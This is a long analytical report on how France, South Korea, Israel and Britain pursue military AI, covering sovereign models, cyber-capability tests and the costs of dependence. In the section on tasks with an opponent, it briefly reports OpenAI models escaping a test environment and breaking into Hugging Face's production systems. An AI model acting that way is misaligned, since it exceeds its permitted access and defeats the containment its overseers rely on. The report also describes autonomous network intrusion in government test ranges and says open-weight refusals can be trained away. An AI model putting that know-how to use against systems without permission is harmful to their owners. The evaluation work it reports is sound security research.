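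The ministry has a classified supercomputer for secret work, ASGARD, which began operating in September 2025. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) calls it Europe's most powerful supercomputer for defence AI. The French company Orange manages its software and France fully controls its operation, but the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and Nvidia supplied the AI chips. Lecornu said it has nearly 1,000 of them.

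That is plenty for running models. Mistral's newest large model needs four to eight recent Nvidia chips, so 1,000 chips of that type could hold more than 100 copies. But Mistral used 3,800 chips for two months to train the model, and 1,000 similar chips would need more than seven months with nothing else running on them. France's armed forces could therefore adapt Mistral's models on their own computers, but could not easily take over producing new ones.

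The ministry acknowledges that it depends on foreign hardware. It wants strict security rules for foreign suppliers now and European chips in the long run. Its budget for defence AI was 130 million euros in 2024 and should double by 2030, when the current military spending plan ends. Even the doubled budget would be tiny compared with what American AI companies spend, so France's armed forces have to build on models that Mistral develops mainly for other customers.

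### Mistral Large 4 and its cyber version

The newest of these models, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion weights. Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres and offered an online preview on 6 October 2026. ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s'allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité* reports that Mistral published the weights on 29 October. Mistral advertises the model as European but trained it on Nvidia chips.

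Anyone may run Mistral's Large 4, modify it, train it further and pass on the result. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, companies that want to sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Mistral, but an organisation using it internally does not. The French ministry could therefore have downloaded Large 4 without a framework agreement. The agreement adds Mistral's help in adapting models, and perhaps access to models Mistral does not publish.

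In its announcement, Mistral presented open release as insurance, arguing that companies and states should not depend on a supplier that could arbitrarily disable their cyber defences. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, as saying that once the weights are out "it's impossible to contain access". He meant this as both a promise to users and an admission, since France cannot lose access to Large 4 but also cannot keep Russia from having it.

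Mistral trained the public version to refuse malicious requests and reports that the model refuses 96.6% of them in tests. As with other open-weight models, users can probably train the refusals away. In its risk assessment, Mistral accepts that the model could help some users carry out real cyberattacks.

Mistral restricts access to a specialised version that is better at some advanced security work, such as breaking into a network to test it and analysing software flaws. It vets customers and makes them promise to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to examine. One customer is Orange's digital security arm, Orange Cyberdefense, whose clients include public bodies. It plans to use the model first to test clients' defences and investigate breaches, on computers in Europe, CNA reported.

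Mistral Large 4 is the French model that comes closest to being competitive and closed. There is no public evidence that French forces use it in operations, though they may well have tried it. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* says Mistral planned to give selected security companies and state authorities private access before the public release, so they could examine the model's cyber abilities more thoroughly. It also suggests that AMIAD would be interested in the model's ability to locate objects in satellite and aerial images.

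The restricted version fits poorly with Mistral's case for open models. In May 2026 Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, called the debate about Anthropic's Mythos "fear-mongering", according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Five months later Mistral was vetting customers for its own strongest cyber model. The vetting is a sensible precaution, but it lets Mistral decide who may use the model, and any customer without the weights can lose access. A German or Polish agency in that position would depend on a French company, and ultimately on the French government.

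### Arcadia, the French answer to Maven

France is also building its own integrating software, which is harder to replace than the model. Arcadia, a command system launched in 2025, is meant to do much of what Palantir's Maven does. Mistral, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI, a maker of image-analysis software, are helping to develop it.

Boursorama's *IA de défense* describes three layers. The bottom layer consists of computers, including large data centres in France and small servers that fit in a command post, ship or vehicle. The middle layer is Artemis IA, a platform that combines satellite images, intercepted signals, maps and other data. French military intelligence has used it since 2023. The top layer consists of applications for tasks such as sharing the operational picture or selecting targets, which different companies can supply.

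The French Army needs the small servers because its officers expect to lose their connections often, through jamming or the need to stay silent. General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, says the system will be extremely decentralised, so that if the enemy destroys one command post, the others can keep working. A server in a vehicle is unlikely to hold a model with a trillion weights, so forward units would need smaller models than headquarters.

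Arcadia is still used far less than Maven. NATO's staff began training on Maven in August 2025. The French Army has tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France, and at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Deployment should begin in late 2027 with messaging and file sharing, and logistics and targeting will come later.

The two systems will have to work together because French officers also serve in NATO headquarters that use Maven. Justel says Maven did not incorporate the alliance's common standards for connecting national networks. Palantir replied that Maven follows the standards' principles and that it was working with NATO on formal certification, according to Vlădescu (2026), in *Franța va testa cu NATO alternativa la Maven Smart, Arcadia*. Admiral Vandier said he had fought a "battle" with Palantir to get it to show that Maven could work with other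 companies' products. He announced a first test of Maven alongside Arcadia in Latvia on 27 October.

France would like other European countries to share Arcadia, but its bid for European Union funding failed. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was judged too typically French for the time being. This is a recurring problem for national alternatives to American software. Tighter French control over Arcadia gives neighbouring countries less reason to consider it theirs.

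France also has to make sure its weapons can work with AI that their manufacturers didn't build. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses so that new systems can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD. Without such clauses, the maker of a ship's command system could prevent the navy from connecting a French model to it, or charge heavily for the connection.

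### South Korea's plan to train on military secrets

South Korea has more than one developer of large models, but its armed forces have further to go in using them. On 2 September 2026 Jeon Jun-beom, who directs AI planning at the defence ministry, presented a plan for a family of military models. The ministry will start from a general-purpose model developed in a programme of the Ministry of Science and ICT. It will then train the model on military vocabulary, procedures and data in three stages, described by 김 (2026), in *[현장] 국방부, 독자 AI 기반 '전장 특화모델' 만든다…'소버린 AI' 본격화*:

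| Model | Training data | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| General defence model | Public defence data | General tasks |
| Administrative model | Non-public data | Administration and support |
| Battlefield model | Secret data | Command decisions and weapon systems |

The order makes sense because models can memorise parts of their training data. Someone who steals the weights of a model trained on war plans might be able to extract passages from those plans, so the ministry will have to guard the weights as carefully as the documents. The battlefield model will therefore almost certainly be closed, even if the original model is public. South Korea would also find it hard to share the model with allies.

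Whenever the science ministry's programme produces a better base model, the defence ministry will have to repeat its own training and tests to benefit from it. A cheaper method is to let an unmodified model search secret documents when it needs them, as NATO's Maven does. Further training is more useful when the model has to learn military habits of reasoning or how to handle unfamiliar kinds of data, rather than look up facts.

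The ministry also wants a common software platform, because separate projects have scattered data and duplicated functions. The platform would include modules that any command system could use to analyse images of targets, help draw up the situation map and recommend courses of action. The ministry hopes the work will produce a "Korean Palantir". It has identified 150 important datasets, including records of command exercises and coastal surveillance, and may give some data directly to companies with good enough security.

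Five centres in South Korea will give companies and researchers access to military data, AI chips, secure networks and workspace. The first has opened with Ajou University in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The Pangyo centre will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect dangerous chemicals, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. A centre in Yongsan will use classified data for command systems, and one in Daejeon will work on AI agents. The Busan centre will work on maritime logistics, and the Yangjae centre on automatic target recognition for the air force.

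Only part of this concerns language models. The robots address South Korea's shortage of young men to conscript, which gives the armed forces a reason to want AI even if they never lose access to American models. South Korea also has reason to fear losing that access, since Washington had a South Korean telecommunications company removed from the group using Mythos earlier in the year.

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, is competing for military AI work. On 18 September its cloud business showed 550 defence officials a video of a system that detects artillery fire in a simulated battle, links it to nearby units and terrain, and alerts the commander. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a former vice defence minister, who had joined the company the month before, presented its proposals. Naver also offered to send engineers to work inside the military's closed network, much as Palantir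 does for its customers. This was a sales demonstration, so it isn't evidence that South Korean forces have such a system.

### A Korean model for attack and another for defence

South Korea has a separate project for cyber security, the field where it is most affected by restrictions on American models. The science ministry chose a group of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom. Naver's group will build two models, one for defence derived from Naver's HyperCLOVA X and one for attack derived from LG's EXAONE.

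The two are meant to complement each other to detect, analyse and respond to attacks. For example, an attack model can look for ways into a power company's network so that the company can close them before a real intruder uses them. The same skill would be useful against North Korean networks. But the project is officially civilian, and defence is only one of seven sectors in which the group will test the models, along with energy, finance, telecommunications and others.

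The Korean government is contributing up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months. Naver plans to add 4,000 of its own and LG another 256 of an older type, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*. The state is supplying about 6% of the chips for what it calls a sovereign model. The total is a little over 4,500 chips, all made by Nvidia. That is comparable to what Mistral used for Large 4, though the Korean group starts from existing models and may not use all its chips at once.

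The group will train the models on about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from the operators of critical infrastructure. Records of how Korean power plants and banks are built and attacked may be the group's best asset, because American and Chinese developers do not have them. Publishing a model trained on these records would be risky, and publishing the attack version would be riskier. The weights of both versions will probably stay unpublished, though the companies have published the weights of other models in the same families.

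### Israel and other countries with language models

Israel's best-known military language model is for surveillance. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been training a model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Commercial models had learned mostly from written, formal Arabic, and the unit needed one that understood the spoken dialects. Reservists from technology companies helped build it. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had entered service.

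The model is fully closed, since an intelligence agency built it from secret data for its own use. It has an advantage over frontier models in one narrow area, because no company has the same recordings. For general work, Israel's armed forces have relied heavily on American companies, so in 2025 Microsoft was able to withdraw services from Unit 8200's parent ministry.

Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, India and Russia also have companies or institutes that train language models, but their armed forces may not use them. A ministry may well prefer a better foreign model with open weights to a weaker domestic one. There is much less firm evidence that these countries' forces rely on domestic models than there is for France.

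### Which of them are competitive and closed?

The programmes with some claim to the description compare as follows.

| Model | Who has the weights | Open or closed | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Anyone | Open | Released October 2026 |
| Large 4, cyber version | Mistral and possibly some partners | Closed | Vetted customers |
| Berthier | French Army | Apparently closed | Staff work |
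| South Korean battlefield model | Probably the defence ministry | Closed | Planned |
| Naver and LG cyber models | Naver's group | Probably closed | In development |
| Unit 8200's Arabic model | Unit 8200 | Closed | Unconfirmed |

The cyber version of Large 4 fits best. The public version is among the stronger open-weight models for security work, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the preview ranked in the top five on one independent index. That is good enough to be useful, but it does not show that the model matches the strongest American ones, some of which only a few hundred organisations can use.

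The other closed models are narrow or unfinished. Berthier writes summaries for staff officers, and Unit 8200's model processes a particular kind of speech. An enemy that obtained either would learn something about French or Israeli intelligence, but would hardly gain a better general-purpose model than it could download for free. The South Korean models may be more capable, but nobody will be able to test them for at least several months.

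Commercial pressure partly explains why the strongest model on the list is open. Mistral is much smaller than its American competitors, and it can attract customers by promising that nobody can take the model away from them. Publishing the weights is the simplest way to make that promise believable. A government that wanted exclusive use of the next version of Large 4 would have to compensate Mistral for losing its other customers.

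### Sales to other armed forces

There appears to be no public record of a middle power selling a closed general-purpose model to another state's armed forces. The nearest case is NATO's use of Mistral Small, but that model comes from an open-weight family, so its use gives France little control over the alliance.

French models may also reach foreign forces inside other products. If Helsing builds a Mistral model into its software, any army that buys the software gets the model too. Mistral quotes Booz Allen, the American defence contractor, praising Large 4's ability to find flaws in source code and saying that Booz Allen can adapt the model to its clients' needs. American agencies could therefore come to use a French model for security work, although a favourable test does not mean that a contract is near.

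Arcadia could become a more conventional export. Justel says several European countries are interested, and that some have told him they chose Maven only because there was no alternative. He has an interest in selling the system, and none of these countries has publicly committed to it. RSIS sees a market for France among states that want to avoid choosing between the United States and China.

Those states would have to decide how much they trust France. Buyers of Arcadia would depend on French companies for updates, and buyers of Mistral's cyber version would have to accept Mistral's rules on its use. India has already faced a similar problem with the Rafale, which France sold it without the source code.

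## How far second-tier models lag, and which military tasks they can do

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest general-purpose model from any middle power, but it is well behind the best American models and several Chinese ones. How much this matters to an army depends on the task. A translation only has to be accurate enough for the officer who reads it, whereas a team defending a network is competing with attackers who may have a better model.

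### Scores on a general index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is one of the most widely quoted comparisons of AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is mainly text-based and in English, and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company rebuilt it in late October 2026. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that 60% of the score now comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train their models on. One coding test has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and scores a model's work by whether the project's maintainers would accept it.

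The table gives scores on the new version. The American models' scores come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the Chinese models' from ITHome, and Mistral's from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

| Model | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 65 |
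| GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | Closed | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | Closed | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Promised for early November | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Published | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Published | 26 |

Second-tier models score much lower on the new version of the index. The preview of Mistral Large 4 fell from 38 to 26, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to about 57. ITHome thinks developers had tuned their models to the public questions. The new index also gives more weight to long tasks that a model does by itself, which could explain part of the change.

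Artificial Analysis called the preview of Mistral Large 4 the "most intelligent model from outside the US and China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Every South Korean and Canadian model that Artificial Analysis had ranked by October must therefore have scored lower. That could change, since Canada's Cohere is raising up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, partly to develop new models, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026).

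An overall score also hides large differences between subjects. Raschka scores Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Most headquarters staff work is more like knowledge work than coding or science.

### From points to months

A gap of 39 points is a poor measure of how many months a model lags. One way to estimate that is to find the older American model that performed about as well. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scored 150.1 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released eight months earlier in October 2025, scored 150.5. But the uncertainty range for the Kimi model's score is about nine points wide, which is equal to about eight months of progress.

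In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the same approach to hacking skills. It found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on a long attack against a simulated network. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

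Mistral Large 4 scores below the leading Chinese open-weight models on the general index, so its overall lag is probably closer to a year. All these lags could be longer if unreleased American models are counted.

### The British-American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model earns credit for each step towards taking control of the browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of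 the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If attempts are independent, an attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of getting in, while one whose model succeeds six times in ten needs three. But with only ten runs, Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network each attempt would give a security team another chance to notice the attacker.

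The testers had built a route through the network and gave the models initial access. The American models ran without their safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude and ChatGPT. If it did, the answers would have included few working exploits, because those models normally refuse to write them for the public. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, any middle power that used distillation to catch up in cyber operations would face the same problem.

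The American models have improved a great deal since July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, though the company may not have used exactly the same set-up as the two institutes.

### The December 2026 test

AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two of that year's models broke in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the network simulates a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. AISI did not plant a way in. The models began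 on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both successful models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

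Some conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thinks it may have underestimated the models in other respects, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results.

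Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the test did not show a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

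The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra matters most for a country with a second-tier model. OpenAI released them a few months apart, yet Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run. A test with a single goal can exaggerate the difference, because a model that nearly reaches the goal still fails. Other tests show a smaller but still large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

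Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag by four to six months. But AISI cautions that its earlier results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps, so the estimate may not hold.

### Calculating the lag

A developer with a smaller budget lags behind, and the lag can grow even if that developer keeps improving. The result of a training run depends on effective training compute, which is the amount spent multiplied by how much computing each dollar buys and how efficiently the developer's methods turn computing into ability.

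Suppose, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, that the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year and the computing that chips deliver per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Suppose also that better methods make each unit of computing 2.8 times as productive each year, which halves the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. This last rate is the least certain. Together, the three rates multiply the leader's effective compute by about 14.6 (3.5 × 1.49 × 2.8) every year.

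A follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. The leader's effective compute grows 14.6-fold a year, so it grows tenfold in log 10 / log 14.6 = 0.86 years, and the follower is always about ten months behind.

If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's budget and its spending stays flat, better chips and methods still multiply its effective compute by about 4.2 (1.49 × 2.8) every year. It needs about nineteen months (log 10 / log 4.2 = 1.6 years) to reach the level at which the leader started, and by then the leader has moved further ahead. The table shows how the lag changes from this starting point.

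| Follower's budget | Lag at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Doubles each year | 10 months | 13 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| Stays flat | 10 months | 16 months | 22 months | 27 months |

If the leader's spending only doubled each year, as the lower estimates suggest, a follower with a tenth of its budget would be thirteen months behind rather than ten, because the leader would take thirteen months to grow tenfold. But the follower could keep that lag constant much more cheaply, by doubling its own budget each year.

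If an American competitor trained a model on 100,000 similar chips for as long as Mistral trained Large 4 on its 3,800, it would use 26 times as much computing, and the formula would put Mistral almost fifteen months behind. Test results give a rough estimate of a year, but both figures are too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

The formula assumes that both developers have equal access to the best methods, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret. If the follower learned of each improvement six months late, its lag would grow by a little over two months. Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag.

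The calculation also assumes that a follower with money can buy chips. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. France and South Korea can buy from Nvidia more easily, but only as long as American export policy allows it.

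Finally, effective compute is an imperfect measure of military usefulness. A ten-month lag might be barely noticeable in a translation, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less than ten months behind GPT-6 Astra, could not break into Zero Energy at all.

### Tasks with a fixed standard

A model that matches the frontier of a year ago is probably good enough for much of the paperwork in a headquarters, such as translating a captured maintenance manual, finding a paragraph in a set of regulations, or converting fuel reports into common units. If the model does these tasks correctly, its output does not become worse when someone else releases a better model.

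Civilian tests support this, though none uses military documents. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports results for a preview of Mistral Large 4. The preview scored 54.7% on a financial analysis test, compared with 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.8% on a legal test, compared with 5.4%. But it scored only 22.7% on a test of carrying out tasks through a computer's command line, compared with 59.6% for GPT-6 Astra. An army could reasonably use Mistral's model to search contracts and a different one to manage its servers.

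Mistral easily beat GPT-6 Astra on the legal tasks but still failed more than four-fifths of them. A second-tier model may be as good as a frontier model at a job that neither does reliably, so a person would have to check the work of both.

A model's performance also depends on the language it is used in. The Intelligence Index is in English, and Artificial Analysis measures performance in other languages separately. In its own trial, Journal du Net found that Mistral Large 4 wrote better French than GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, but was weaker at analysis. French or Korean officers would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of their own documents than from a global ranking.

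### Tasks with an opponent

For other tasks, a military needs a better model whenever its opponent gets one. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Import Imperatives* that effective defence requires AI as good as the adversary's, because attackers will have stolen models, jailbreaks or open-weight models close to the frontier. Searching for unknown software flaws is the clearest case. If an attacker's model finds a flaw that the defender's model misses, the defender won't know to fix it.

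Britain has used its access to frontier models in two pilot schemes that have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A weaker model might have found many of these, and the government has not published a comparison. But defenders have most reason to worry about the flaws that only the strongest models can find.

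Leicht's argument is less convincing for everyday network defence. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in a year, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* notes that most successful attacks use known flaws, weak passwords or deception. A ministry does not need a frontier model to install updates within hours or take old systems off the internet. These measures also help against an attacker with a frontier model, though Zero Energy shows that good protections may not be enough if nobody is watching the network.

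A defender with weaker models can sometimes stop an attack too. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face and reached its production systems, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder. This is only partly reassuring, because the OpenAI models had already got in before the defenders stopped them.

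The comparison also depends on which version of a frontier model the ministry is allowed to use. On Artificial Analysis's index of cyber skills, reported by Tom's Hardware, Mistral Large 4's preview scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 33. GPT-6 Astra declined some of the tasks and got 0% on one of the index's three tests. On another, it scored 37% to Mistral's 16%. A ministry with an unrestricted version of GPT-6 Astra would have a much stronger tool than Mistral's model, but one with only the public version might get more security work done with Mistral's.

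Sorting intelligence can move from one group of tasks to the other. A model a year behind the best may be good enough to summarise honest reports, but it may not be if an enemy uses a newer model to write thousands of false ones. Planning is harder to classify because the CSIS tests and Payne's war games measured how readily models escalate rather than whether their plans would work.

| Task | Is the frontier's level of a year ago enough? | Main reason |
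|---|---|---|
| Translation, summaries and document search | Usually | The standard does not depend on an opponent |
| Supply records | Usually | Staff can check the results against known quantities |
| Sorting intelligence | Often | Enemy deception can raise the standard |
| Planning operations | Unclear | Existing tests do not measure the quality of plans |
| Routine network defence | Often | Most attackers use known weaknesses |
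| Finding new software flaws | No | Attackers may find them first |
| Attacking well-defended networks | No | A weaker model may never succeed |

### Secret data and good software

A ministry can make a second-tier model much more useful by connecting it to its own records. Even the best model cannot work out how much fuel a brigade has left without the brigade's reports. Unit 8200's recordings give its Arabic model a similar advantage. For such work, data and integration software probably matter more than a year of progress in frontier models.

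There is less evidence from operations than sellers of national models suggest. Alias Robotics, a security company, says its "sovereign" model supported more than 60 analysts at Locked Shields 2026, a cyber-defence exercise, and helped restore a completely compromised cloud system in 14 minutes. This is a useful example of a model built into a team's work, but the company is describing its own product and does not say how long the analysts would have taken with another model or none.

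ExploitBench tells a model where each of 41 browser flaws is, but Kimi K3 still could not turn any of them into full control of the browser. More information would probably not have helped, because Kimi K3 lacked the skill to use what it had.

Secret data may help most in defending software that only the armed forces have. A ministry can let its model read the source code of a command system, while an attacker usually has only the compiled version or no copy at all. Unless the attacker has stolen the code, a defender with an older model could therefore find flaws before an attacker with a newer one. Commercial software offers no such advantage, because the attacker can study the same browser or operating system, and the side with the better model will probably find more flaws.

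## What a state can do without its own frontier model

A state without a frontier model can bargain for access to someone else's, license a private copy, download an open-weight model, or build a laboratory with its allies. The table's hosting costs are estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski, and its times are approximate.

| Option | Cost | Time needed | Protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
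| Negotiated access | Fees and political concessions | Months | Waiting behind others for new models | The supplier's government changes its mind |
| Licensed closed weights, hosted at home | A licence, plus hosting | Months, if the servers exist | Sudden cut-off and foreign access to data | The developer withholds the next version |
| Open weights, hosted at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Weeks to months, if the servers exist | Sudden cut-off, foreign access to data and loss of a licence | Developers stop publishing |
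| Shared laboratory | Billions of dollars, repeatedly | Years | Foreigners withholding new models | Partners disagree, or the models fall behind |

### Britain's bargain with Washington

Britain is a good test of negotiated access because few allies are closer to the United States. It has strong AI research but no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind began in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

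On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States. A British taskforce for getting AI to the armed forces will work with the Pentagon's chief AI office on systems that both countries can use, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham gave no further detail in the speech. He announced no guarantee of continued access to American models, which Britain cannot get from anyone else.

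British forces already rely heavily on American software. The defence ministry paid Palantir $375 million in the decade to March 2026, though its published contracts with the company were worth only $128 million, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. More than 80% of the money went to contracts awarded without competitive bidding. The ministry did not seek other bids for a further $320 million contract either, saying only Palantir had the expertise.

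Palantir could also win up to £750 million of defence work over five years under a wider partnership, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. The work includes tools that more quickly give commanders options for attacking a target. These tools would form part of a planned "Digital Targeting Web", which the government says will have many suppliers. Having many suppliers protects Britain only if another supplier could take over Palantir's part.

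Naval Technology (2025) reported that the ministry's Google Cloud contract is for sharing intelligence with the United States. Losing that service in a dispute with Washington might matter less than it sounds, because the United States would probably stop sharing the intelligence anyway.

Chi Onwurah, the MP who calls the Cloud Act a "kill switch", sees the same danger in recent White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. She doubts that Britain could build a competitor to the American cloud companies alone and wants it to work with France and Germany, The Straits Times reported. She says that Amazon and Microsoft supply up to 80% of the cloud services the government buys, but that officials do not know the exact figure. The government would need to know which services it could lose before it could plan for losing them.

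War on the Rocks (2026) adds that Britain could suffer from an accidental failure as well as a deliberate one, and has little leverage over American developers. Even Britain's right to test their models depends on trust and goodwill. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute (The Business Times).

It is unclear what Britain has promised in return for the partnership. It can offer the institute's skill in testing models, and perhaps experience from Ukraine. On 24 August Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so that it can train military AI on battlefield data. The British AI minister called this "AI sovereignty in practice", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026). Few countries have such data,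 so it is a plausible bargaining chip, though Britain would presumably need Ukraine's consent to share it with the Americans.

The United Arab Emirates made more visible concessions for its AI partnership with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. It was still subject to the licence requirement for advanced chips that Washington added in November.

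Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, legal remedies and exemptions for allies. These terms would make a repeat of the June 2026 order less likely. But compensation a year later would not help a headquarters that lost its model overnight. An army that relies on such terms therefore also needs something it can run without the supplier.

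### Licensing a private copy

A developer can give a customer the weights of a closed model to run on the customer's own computers. Claude Gov is the best-documented case. Anthropic could not interfere with the Pentagon's copy, but it decided whether to supply the next version. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, which gives some idea of the price.

A foreign ministry would face an extra obstacle because the developer's government can control the export of weights. The June order required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If a ministry had held a licensed copy of Mythos, it would have kept working, but the ministry might have needed American permission to pass it to its own contractors.

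The developer would also worry about theft. A stolen copy of a model like Mythos would give a hostile state the same hacking capabilities, and the developer could not take it back. Leicht, who favours importing American AI, expects sensitive uses to require high-security data centres and suitable contracts. Many ministries would have to build one of these data centres before a developer trusted them with the weights of its best model.

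The contract would also have to say whether the ministry may retrain the model to remove refusals, and whether it may keep using its copy after the licence expires. India's experience with the Rafale shows why a buyer should settle such questions before paying. In wartime a ministry might ignore an expired licence, but the developer would be unlikely to send it an upgrade.

### Downloading a model and keeping it

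An open-weight model avoids most of these negotiations. Chatham House, the British think tank, considers foreign open models a much better dependency for middle powers than foreign closed ones, though still a dependency. The weights are often free, so most of the money goes on the computers and the people who run them.

A copy of Kimi K3 fits on about twenty chips, but its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64. At the 2022 launch price of $34,000 each, 64 chips would cost about $2.2 million. Ten sets would cost about $22 million, not including buildings, power, security and staff. This chip cost is consistent with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for the whole system.

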